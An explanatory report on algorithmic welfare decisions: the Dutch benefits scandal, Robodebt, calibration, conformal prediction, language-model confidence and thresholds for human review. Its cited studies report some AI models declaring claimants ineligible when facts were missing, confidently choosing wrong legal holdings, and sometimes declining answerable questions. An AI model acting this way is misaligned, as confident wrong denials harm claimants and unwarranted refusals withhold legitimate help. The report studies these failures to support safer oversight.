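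Toeslagen also had a financial motive, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods.

Appeals did not correct the strict reading for years, because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld it until October 2019. A Dutch parent could therefore get a full review of the facts and still lose the entire benefit over a €200 shortfall. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, often won at the tribunal, but the department carried on regardless.

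### How many of the victims the model selected

Nobody has a reliable count of the families harmed. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. But official recognition is a poor measure of harm. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the newspaper NRC spoke to seven people closely involved in the assessments and reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Other parents may have been harmed but never applied.

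The harm to individual families is better documented. Amnesty International describes parents who lost jobs and homes, became ill, or divorced under the strain of debts that could reach tens of thousands of euros.

The model accounts for a minority of the recognised victims. Between 2014 and 2019 it selected 20,022 people for childcare checks, and by January 2024 the compensation body had recognised 4,451 of them as victims. That is less than a quarter of the 19,000 parents paid by 2021, and more victims were recognised after that. The figures for the model omit 2013, for which records are incomplete, and some of the 4,451 may have been recognised because of a different check in another year.

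Parents also came to officials' attention by routes other than the model. Toeslagen checked people simply because they received large benefits, and it carried out checks after the end of the year without the model. A fraud team known as CAF investigated childminding agencies and the parents who used them. Auditdienst Rijk's *Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken* (2020) traces the affair to one such investigation, after which officials stopped parents' ongoing payments. In another fraud inquiry, officials received a tip about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality and looked up all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality discriminatory as well, but officials had searched manually, without the model.

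To find out whether selection by the model led to harsher treatment, the benefits agency compared 600 of the model's childcare cases with 600 from the list of people with large benefits. It had picked 100 cases in each group because the parents were recognised victims. Among the remaining 500 in each, it found 146 recognised victims in the model's group and 145 in the other. Officials sent few reminders in either group, but they marked more of the model's cases for special handling (233 against 186), which sent every later change to a manual check. A high score could therefore subject a parent to manual checks for years, although these rarely led to new requests for evidence.

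The agency's own staff reviewed the files, and two outside professors validated the design and results. The agency took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so it could not test whether the model's selections led to more cuts. The comparison suggests that officials were about equally strict however a case reached them, but the model still exposed more foreign and low-income parents to that strictness.

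### Compensation, and the call to stop profiling

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. Almost six years later, it is still working out what it owes many of them. It has finished nearly all the full assessments, according to the *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), and is now dealing with claims for additional damage.

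The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to this extra compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose to have their damage assessed by a foundation, SGH. It completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet that deadline. The ministry's own online service can make an offer in a month, about a third of the time SGH takes.

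Children's claims are also unsettled. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. In September, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of all cases in which the authorities removed children from their homes would not go ahead for now.

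The scandal also prompted a wider inquiry into profiling. In May 2026 the state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) called on the government to replace its current data-driven profiling with random checks or checks on everyone. Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026) argues that models trained on past enforcement repeat its biases, that people seldom know they have been profiled, and that agencies often fail to show that profiling works better than random checks. If the government continues anyway, the commission wants it to show that its profiling has no discriminatory effects.

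In the example above, random checks would find 228 serious errors, compared with the model's 1,600. But those figures are for a model that performs well, and the Dutch agency's 2024 studies do not show that its model did. The studies compared the model's selections with other targeted checks rather than with a random sample, and many of the "errors" may have been missing paperwork. The commission also points out that profiling can weaken compliance if people outside the profile expect fewer checks and take more risks.

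The benefits agency disagrees with a complete halt. In its 2024 study, it argued that it receives too many applications to check them all by hand and still needs to select by risk. By then it was already running a second pilot of a new model for rent benefit. On 10 June 2026, Beckerman asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The government has said it will respond when it replies to the commission's final report.

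## Measuring and stating the uncertainty in a decision

In both Robodebt and the Dutch scheme, nobody handling a case could see what was uncertain about it. Robodebt letters stated exact sums, and the Dutch officials who checked an application could not see its score or why it had been selected. To show uncertainty, an agency has to identify its source, because different sources need different remedies. For example, a payslip can establish what a claimant earned in March but cannot resolve an ambiguous regulation.

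### Five sources of doubt

The simplest kind of uncertainty comes from missing evidence. For example, an agency may know how much a claimant earned in a year but not in which fortnights she earned it, while she, her employer or her bank has a document that would show this.

Data can also be present but wrong. Robodebt's software counted some people's earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. A claimant who knows which entry to dispute can use a payslip to correct their own case, but the agency still has to fix the matching for everyone else.

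Sometimes the law is unclear. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from unemployment insurance in Colorado. A worker quits after her employer cuts her pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and her claim depends partly on whether the cut was "unreasonable". Under the state's guidance, the adjudicator should consider factors such as the employer's finances and whether the cut applied to other workers. Even if documents could establish all of that, two competent adjudicators might still disagree.

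Model error is a mistake the software makes even though the facts on file are correct and the law is clear. A programmer may have coded a rule wrongly, or a language model may read a weekly payslip as a monthly one. One way to look for such errors is to change a legally irrelevant detail and see whether the answer changes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) does this with 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits, checking whether models call people from some social groups eligible more often than others.

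Finally, equally accurate models can give different results for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose an agency trains ten risk models, each right in 85% of cases, and six of them flag a claimant's file while four do not. Whether she is checked then depends on which model the agency installed. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that developers can find such cases by retraining the model with different settings or slightly different data. They want developers to tell the agencies that use a model which people this disagreement affects. The problem may be smaller in practice than in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' reoffending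 agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case. An agency should therefore measure the disagreement before assuming that it is severe.

| Source of doubt | Example | Can a document from the claimant cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Pay known for the year but not the fortnight | Yes, if it exists and she can get it |
| Wrong or mismatched data | One employer recorded under two names | Often in her own case, but the fault remains for others |
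| Unclear law | Whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" | No; a supervisor, policy office or tribunal has to decide |
| Model error | A weekly payslip read as a monthly one | No; the right document is already on file |
| Disagreement between equally good models | Six of ten models flag her file | No, though good evidence can make the prediction unnecessary |

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training data or better retrieval could reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or gaps in the input and which it calls irreducible. That division can mislead a benefits agency. A missing payslip is a gap in the input that more training can't fill, but a phone call to the employer might.

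### The range that an annual total allows

The claimant in the Robodebt example received A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in all, and her employer reported earnings of A$26,000 for the whole year. If *y* is what she earned in a fortnight and B(*y*) is the benefit she was entitled to at that level of earnings, her debt is

D = the sum of 500 − B(*y*) over the 13 fortnights in which she claimed.

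B(*y*) is never below 0 or above 500, so her debt has to be between A$0 and A$6,500. The annual total is consistent with both ends. If she earned all the money after she stopped claiming, she owes nothing. If she earned at least A$1,100 in each of the 13 fortnights, she was entitled to no benefit and owes all of it, and that would take only A$14,300 of the A$26,000. Every amount in between is possible too. The tax record therefore does not rule out a single debt that the payment record had left open. (A smaller total would be more informative. Had she earned A$5,000 in the year, the most she could owe is A$2,250.)

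The department's system should have shown a possible overpayment of A$0 to A$6,500 instead of a debt of A$5,850. It should also have listed the dates of the 13 fortnights in which her earnings were unverified and noted that payslips for those fortnights would settle the amount.

Someone who was out of work in those fortnights has no payslips for them, so the agency should also accept bank statements, or a contract or first payslip with a start date. It should be prepared to ask the employer itself. Even partial evidence can lower the maximum debt. If bank statements show no wages in ten of the 13 fortnights, and she had no other way of being paid, the most she can owe falls to A$1,500.

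This range doesn't depend on a statistical model or on what other people earned. It holds for this claimant as long as the recorded payments and the annual total are right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Many outputs do depend on a model, and then the agency needs to know how far to trust the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its answers turn out right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80 in 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right. To measure the departure from this, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

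ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the confidence in an answer, *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of answers. Lower is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81.

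Suppose three systems each calculate 100 benefit amounts and get 70 of them right.

| System | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every case | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% for 60 cases (54 right), 40% for 40 cases (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 95% for every case | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps a caseworker decide which calculations to check. B therefore gets a better Brier score, although both systems have the same ECE. The Brier score is also a *proper* scoring rule: a system gets its best expected score by reporting its true probabilities, so developers can use it as a training reward.

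An agency can rarely look up a model's calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. General figures would be of limited use anyway, because calibration changes with the difficulty of the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model could therefore look well calibrated across all an agency's cases and still be badly overconfident on the complicated ones. The agency has to measure calibration on its own cases and report the hard ones separately.

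### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the user chooses an error rate, and the method produces a set of answers, or an interval, wide enough to stay within it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version called split conformal prediction. A state could use it to estimate a household's correct monthly SNAP benefit, with intervals meant to miss the true figure at most 10% of the time.

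1. The state trains a model on cases in which auditors have established the correct benefit.
2. It runs the model on other audited cases, which it kept out of the training, and records how far off each estimate was.
3. It sorts these *m* errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (1 − α)(*m* + 1), rounded up, where α is the chosen error rate. With 19 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 18th.
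4. It adds this error to each new estimate and subtracts it. If the 18th error is $60 and the new estimate is $212, the interval is $152 to $272.

If the old and new cases are independent draws from the same population, then

P(the interval contains the correct benefit) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds even for a bad model, because its large errors produce wide intervals. The method also works for categories. For a yes-or-no question about eligibility, it can produce the set {eligible}, the set {ineligible}, or a set containing both if it cannot exclude either answer at the chosen error rate.

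### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over households. Suppose 900 of 1,000 households have steady wages and the other 100 work irregular shifts. If the intervals are right for 855 of the steady-wage households (95%) and only 45 of the shift-working ones, the overall rate is exactly 90%, but more than half of the shift-working households have a wrong interval. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly warns that a method can fail systematically on kinds of cases the model never saw in training and still meet its average.

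*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the chosen rate for every possible combination of characteristics, and therefore for each individual, without further assumptions about how the data are distributed. An agency can get a guarantee for each of several non-overlapping groups by calibrating on each separately, but small groups then have too little data. By the formula in step 3, a 90% interval needs at least nine audited cases from the group, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer cases, the interval has unlimited width. With exactly nine, the 90% interval depends on the single largest error among them.

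The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the old ones. If Congress changes a deduction on 1 October, the September errors no longer show how wrong the model will be. A change in who applies can also break the guarantee, even if the rules stay the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that if difficult cases become more common, the intervals contain the true value less often than the guarantee states. A factory closure that brings in many claims with severance pay could have this effect, and the agency would not notice until auditors had finished reviewing enough of the new cases.

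Two more conditions are important for benefits decisions. The calibration cases have to be a random sample, such as a quality control sample, because files picked by a risk score do not represent the rest. The answers used for calibration also have to be correct. If the agency calibrates on records like the Dutch ones, in which "incorrect" may have meant that a parent did not answer a letter, the guarantee applies to predictions of the agency's past decisions, not of the parent's entitlement.

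### Confidence from a language model

Developers get a confidence figure out of a language model in three main ways. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each a probability given the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 given token 1) × …

If the answer is one word, a developer can read the probability the model assigns to each option, such as 0.8 for "eligible" and 0.2 for "ineligible". Not every vendor makes these probabilities available, so many developers prompt the model to include a confidence level in its output, or run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 40 of 50 answers agree, the confidence is 80%.

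The reliability of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact wording in books, and facts the models could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. None of the questions covered law, and the labs have since released newer models.

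Legal tests are less encouraging, though they have mostly covered cheaper models. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used 5,314 questions about which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) belongs with a citation. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a wrong one and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those cases. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 0.91 when it picked wrongly, and its ECE was 0.29. Demir also tested decision models, a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their ECE was 0.07 to 0.08 in the same comparison. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the cases that had no right one, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the cases that had one.

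AI systems seem particularly likely to make mistakes when the law has changed. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict with a confidence from 1 to 10. Accuracy was 80% to 100% on basic questions such as offer and acceptance. On ten scenarios about a 2018 amendment and related developments, it fell to 70% for ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI. Across all 60, Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of 9 or more in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Ten scenarios is very few, and the prompt told the chatbots to rule as a senior judge would, which discouraged them from expressing doubt. Still, the scenarios included a point the courts had left unsettled, and a caseworker asking about a newly amended benefit rule would be in much the same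 position.

**Token probabilities** tend to do better once recalibrated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted one adjustment factor for each model on 1,000 factual questions and tested it on another 1,000. The adjusted probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 to 0.11, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for confidence stated in words. However, the stated confidence had not been adjusted, and recalibrating it removed most of the gap. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old.

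However, an agency cannot assume that token probabilities that are reliable under one prompt will be reliable under another. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability of the answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the preceding text also changed whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated. The models were small open ones, but larger ones showed the effect too. If a vendor rewords a prompt, the agency has to check the calibration again.

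**Agreement across samples** is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Agreement rose with accuracy in every comparison, so it can help rank answers, but reading 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right would be badly misleading.

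None of these methods measures whether a file contains enough information to decide the case. Afane and colleagues tested whether AI systems recognise missing information. They worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance, and left out one or more critical facts in 56% of them. Every system received the same statutes and state guidance. When the facts were complete, the four commercial systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. When critical facts were missing, GPT 5.2 recognised this in 30% of cases, Gemini 3 in 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM in 8% each. Sonnet 4.5 classified the claimant as ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

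A model can do better than this when the missing material is legal text. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, the older GPT-4o detected missing context in 72% of cases, but it also declined to answer 13% of questions when it had everything it needed.

### What to show

A system could present the Robodebt claimant's file to a caseworker as "90% likely overpaid", "high risk", "A$0 to A$6,500", or "earnings not verified in 13 fortnights".

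The percentage is the most compact option but the least useful for this decision. It does not show whether the doubt comes from a missing payslip, a mismatched employer or the model itself. The claimant cannot use her own documents to challenge it, because it is computed from other people's records. It might also be badly calibrated for people like her. Percentages are useful for ranking files for checking and for setting the threshold for referral to a person, where the agency is choosing among many cases.

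The label "high risk" has the same faults and is vaguer. An agency that wants to use words instead of numbers should at least tie each label to a fixed band of probabilities, so that auditors can check it. Kumaran and colleagues did this with ten classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain". A label helps more if it names the kind of doubt. A caseworker who reads "records disagree", "evidence missing" or "rule unclear" knows whether to call the employer, write to the claimant or ask the policy office.

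The range shows how much money depends on the unknown fact, and it can show that the fact doesn't matter. The SNAP claimant reported $1,400 for March, while her employer reported $1,900. If she is within the income limits on both figures, only the amount of her benefit is in dispute. SNAP deducts 20% of earnings, so the extra $500 counts as $400, but it can also reduce her deduction for housing costs by up to $200. Her net income would then be at most $600 higher and her benefit at most $180 lower. The agency can pay the undisputed part while it checks her earnings. But the range doesn't show how to narrow it.

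The list of unverified facts does, and there is good evidence that software can produce one. Afane and colleagues built a system on Sonnet 4.5 in which one step extracts the legal requirements from the state's guidance, another compares each with the facts of the case, and a third reviews the result. The system decides only if the list of unmet requirements,

G = {requirements that the stated facts do not satisfy},

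contains no critical gap. Otherwise it names what is missing. It was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. Merely instructing GPT 5.2 to hold back when facts were missing raised its score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but cut its score on complete ones from 85% to 68%. The researchers had made the gaps by deleting facts from tidy scenarios, and real files are messier, with ambiguous documents and conflicting accounts.

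Such a list can also do harm, because almost every file contains something unverified, and an agency that demanded proof of every unverified fact would repeat Arizona's apparent mistake over household members. The list should therefore contain only facts that could change the decision or the amount. Dialogue systems face the same problem in choosing what to ask. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) asks them to determine a simulated user's eligibility for several benefits in as few questions as possible.

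For an adverse decision, the best display is a short list of the facts that are still open, with the document that would settle each, and a range for the money at stake. If the doubt comes from the law or the software, the display should also include a label identifying the kind of doubt, because otherwise the agency will ask the claimant for papers that cannot help. None of the studies cited here compares these displays directly, but there is reason to think that showing an answer alone is risky. In a trial with 125 caseworkers, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, found that a wrong chatbot suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on questions that caseworkers otherwise found easy.

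### Whether a probability can prove a debt

Some would object to any percentage in a decision about an individual, because the legal question is whether this person was overpaid, and a frequency among other people doesn't settle that. Suppose 90 of 100 people with similar records were overpaid. If the agency claims money from all 100, it knows in advance that ten of the debts are false, and its case against those ten people is as strong as its case against the other 90.

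The objection is right about this use of probability, and Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if overpaid) ÷ P(evidence if not overpaid).

An employer's report of A$26,000 looks the same whether the claimant earned the money while on benefit or afterwards. If the report is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds that she owes a debt. Any probability of debt that the software then gives her comes from data on other claimants. A first payslip dated after her last benefit payment lowers the odds, because it is much more likely to exist if she wasn't working while on benefit.

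In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish what is true of a person from what the recorded data justify concluding about her. A decision-maker who acts whenever a probability exceeds some threshold accepts that some decisions will be wrong, and choosing the threshold is an ethical choice. A decision can follow that policy and still be wrong about the person. In their view, evidence of such an error gives stronger grounds for reversal than evidence that the model misjudged her data. They write mainly about loans and exam cheating, where the decision-maker often cannot observe the truth. A benefits agency usually can, by obtaining the payslip, so it has less excuse for relying on the probability.

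But excluding probability altogether would go too far. Civil tribunals commonly ask whether a fact is more likely than not, so their findings can be wrong too. If a data match mixes up two employers in one case in 20, a tribunal should know that when it decides how much weight to give the match.

If the missing evidence is never found, the burden of proof determines which end of the range applies. An agency that has to prove a debt can claim only what the evidence about this claimant supports, which is A$0 if it has only the annual total. If payslips show that she earned A$1,100 or more in two of the 13 fortnights, and the rest are unknown, the range becomes A$1,000 to A$6,500 and the agency has proved A$1,000. A new applicant usually bears the burden of proof herself and can lose the whole benefit over one unverified fact, so she needs to know which fact it is before the agency decides.

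## Deciding which cases go to a person

An agency may know which fact is missing from a file but have nobody free to look for it. Caseworkers can examine only some cases closely, so the agency needs a way to choose which ones. One approach is to put a price on each kind of mistake and on caseworkers' time, then calculate when a review is worth the money.

### A rule from three costs

Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that an applicant is ineligible. The agency can grant the claim, deny it or have a reviewer settle the question. Let W be the cost of granting benefits to someone who is ineligible, F the cost of a false denial and R the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

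- grant: *p* × W
- deny: (1 − *p*) × F
- review: R

If *p* is the probability that a claimant is ineligible, granting automatically is cheaper than reviewing when *p* is below R ÷ W, where R is the cost of a review and W is the cost of a wrong grant. Denying automatically is cheaper than reviewing when *p* is above 1 − R ÷ F, where F is the cost of a false denial. With invented costs of $60 for a review, $500 for a wrong grant and $3,000 for a false denial, the agency should grant automatically when *p* is below 0.12, deny automatically when it is above 0.98 and send all other cases to a person.

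The thresholds are lopsided because a false denial costs six times as much as a wrong grant. An agency with no reviewers would switch from granting to denying at 3,000 ÷ 3,500, or about 0.86. A review saves the most at that point, about $369 per case, so an agency with too few reviewers should start with cases near 0.86 rather than those near 0.5, where the software's prediction is least certain.

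### Fallible reviewers and bad probabilities

Reviewers also make mistakes. Let *a* be the share of ineligible applicants who get benefits after a review, and *b* the share of eligible applicants who don't. The second group includes people whom the reviewer misjudges and people who miss an interview or can't produce a document. The expected cost of a review becomes

R + *p* × *a* × W + (1 − *p*) × *b* × F.

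If *a* and *b* are both 10%, the agency should grant when the probability of ineligibility is at most 0.48 and deny when it is above 0.96. The grant threshold moves much further than the denial threshold because a review now carries a 10% risk of a $3,000 loss for anyone who is eligible. For an applicant with a 30% chance of being ineligible, the expected cost is $150 for granting and $285 for reviewing, so a review would do more harm than good.

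| Assumptions | Grant below | Deny above |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of $500, $3,000 and $60; reviewers always right | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Reviews go wrong for 10% of each group | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| A backlog raises the cost of a review to $150 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The agency prices a false denial at $300 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The rule also depends on *p* being calibrated. Suppose the software gives a group of applicants a *p* of at least 0.98, but only 90% of them are ineligible. Each automatic denial then costs $300 on average, five times as much as a review. A calibration error does less damage when *p* is low. If the software gives 0.10 and the true probability is 0.20, an automatic grant costs $100 on average, only $40 more than a review.

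Calibration therefore matters most for automatic denials, where it is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of automatic denials are false, an agency would have to investigate 149 randomly chosen ones and find that none were false. It would have to repeat this whenever the model, the rules or the mix of applicants changed.

### Whose costs count

The agency pays for reviews and wrong grants, but most of the cost of a false denial falls on the claimant. If the agency counts only its own share, perhaps $300 for handling an occasional appeal, it will deny automatically when *p* is above 0.80. If its share is $60 or less, a denial never costs it more than a review, so it would stop reviewing cases and deny anyone with a *p* above 0.11, including people with an 89% chance of being eligible. SNAP's payment error rate pushes states in this direction because it leaves out false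 denials.

Surveys give some idea of how claimants would weigh the mistakes. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the US and the UK. In the first study, a representative US sample compared a public servant who would take eight weeks with an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applicants. On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. In the UK study, about Universal Credit and a four-week wait, participants accepted 5 points per week saved.

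If those percentages refer to all applicants, the American participants treated one false denial as about as bad as 42 weeks of waiting (100 ÷ 2.4), and the British participants treated it as about as bad as 20 weeks.

Claimants were less inclined than other participants to choose the AI program. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program), their answers averaged about six points lower in both countries. This modest gap might reflect a dislike of AI as such. A third study, with 800 Americans, removed the human option and asked people to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about 9% less weight to accuracy than others did but about 50% less to speed, so they were less willing to accept errors in exchange for a faster decision.

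Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 in the UK, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials and vendors who have never claimed benefits may well make the same mistake when they set F. They also cannot assume that a right of appeal makes errors acceptable, since telling UK participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their preferences.

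### Whether to automate denials at all

Some agencies and campaigners oppose automatic denials even when the software's confidence is high. Social Security Scotland automates only favourable decisions, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. The computer awards Scottish Child Payment if an application meets the criteria, and otherwise a caseworker assesses it.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has made a similar promise about a new power to collect bank data. It can ask banks to report accounts that receive Universal Credit and hold more than £16,000, the upper limit on savings. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* rules out automatic decisions about entitlement "on this information alone". This would still allow an automatic decision based on the bank data and something else. In a factsheet, DWP makes a stricter promise that a human will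 always be involved in any later decision that may affect an award. The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE (2025) describe a House of Lords amendment that would require human involvement in any decision to amend a benefit.

One argument for a ban is fairness to the individual. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how far they take individual circumstances into account, how uncertain they are and how much harm they can do. A model can do well on uncertainty even when its data omit the unusual fact that makes a claimant eligible, which a caseworker could learn by phoning her.

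A ban on automatic denials also protects against bad calibration at a fairly low cost. Suppose an agency's automatic denials are right 99% of the time if the software works as intended, but 90% of the time if it is badly calibrated. Compared with using perfect reviewers, automating saves $30 per case if the software works as intended and loses $240 if it is badly calibrated. The agency should therefore keep its reviewers if it thinks the chance of bad calibration is more than one in nine. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, that threshold rises to one in three.

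The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) summarises his view that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* (Psyche), he imagines wealthy parents objecting to low grades their children deserved. If the human reviewers give in, the review adds errors. This objection applies more strongly to relying on appeals than to banning automatic denials, because under a ban the agency reviews every proposed denial, not only those people complain about.

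A human reviewer may also add little. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises governments for relying on human oversight as a safeguard. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, want people involved in individual decisions but acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which forms of oversight work in benefits. They also note that agencies often buy AI to save staff time, but reviewers need enough time, training and authority to overturn its output.

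The best cases for automatic denial are those that require no prediction. In Texas, a bot compares SNAP records with death records from two other agencies. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it sends a notice of adverse action, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). Such a match is far better evidence than a risk score, but death records can also be wrong, and a living person would then lose money for food.

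The ban on automated denials is the better default when a denial would be based on a prediction or on an AI system's reading of documents. Automating these denials would save little, and few agencies could show that their software is accurate enough. But a ban protects only people who get a decision. Families already receiving Scottish Child Payment can get a Best Start Grant automatically. Others have to apply, so an eligible family that doesn't know about the grant gets nothing and has no denial to challenge.

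### Referrals that need no score

Some features of a case, such as conflicting records, are good reasons to involve a person regardless of the software's confidence. When Georgia's bot prepares a SNAP renewal, it flags any mismatch between the new form and the existing record, and a caseworker reviews the case before renewing it. Scotland does the same when details transferred from DWP don't match.

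A missing document or answer is just as easy to detect. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico automatically process the periodic reports in which SNAP households say nothing has changed. If a report is incomplete or shows a change, the software creates a task for a caseworker. Here too, only gaps that could change the benefit should send a case to a person.

Signs of vulnerability, such as homelessness or a serious illness, may not indicate whether a person is eligible, but they increase the harm a wrong decision would do. If a false denial would cost a particular claimant $10,000 instead of $3,000, the threshold for denying her automatically rises from 0.98 to 0.994. Another sign is that someone else manages the claim. DWP calls this person an appointee and warns in its code that bank data may then describe the appointee's account rather than the claimant's.

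A person should also decide questions that require judgement. German law permits a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Colorado's question of whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" would not qualify, because answering it requires judgement. Even if a model assigned an answer a probability of 0.98, that figure would at best predict what most adjudicators would say.

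A new rule is another reason to send a case to a person, because the agency can't yet check the software's calibration under it. The change may also confuse staff. Code for America's *SNAP Policy Choices That Could Cost States Billions* warns that the 2025 federal law makes an already complicated program more complicated. An agency could send a person every case that depends on the new rule until auditors have checked enough of them.

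None of these triggers should stop a payment by itself, because a referral that cuts off a claimant's benefit while she waits for a caseworker is itself an adverse decision.

### Risk scores and AI flags in SNAP

American states also have to choose which approvals to check before paying. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* describes how Arizona uses data to pick high-risk cases for a team of experts. In March 2026 nearly 40 research and data staff from 15 states met to compare their models, according to Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026).

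*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated two ways of directing these checks. Under risk-based review, a model ranks cases by probability of error, and reviewers search the top ones. Nevada and West Virginia bought this kind of tool. Under AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. Michigan's case reader is closer to AI-based review.

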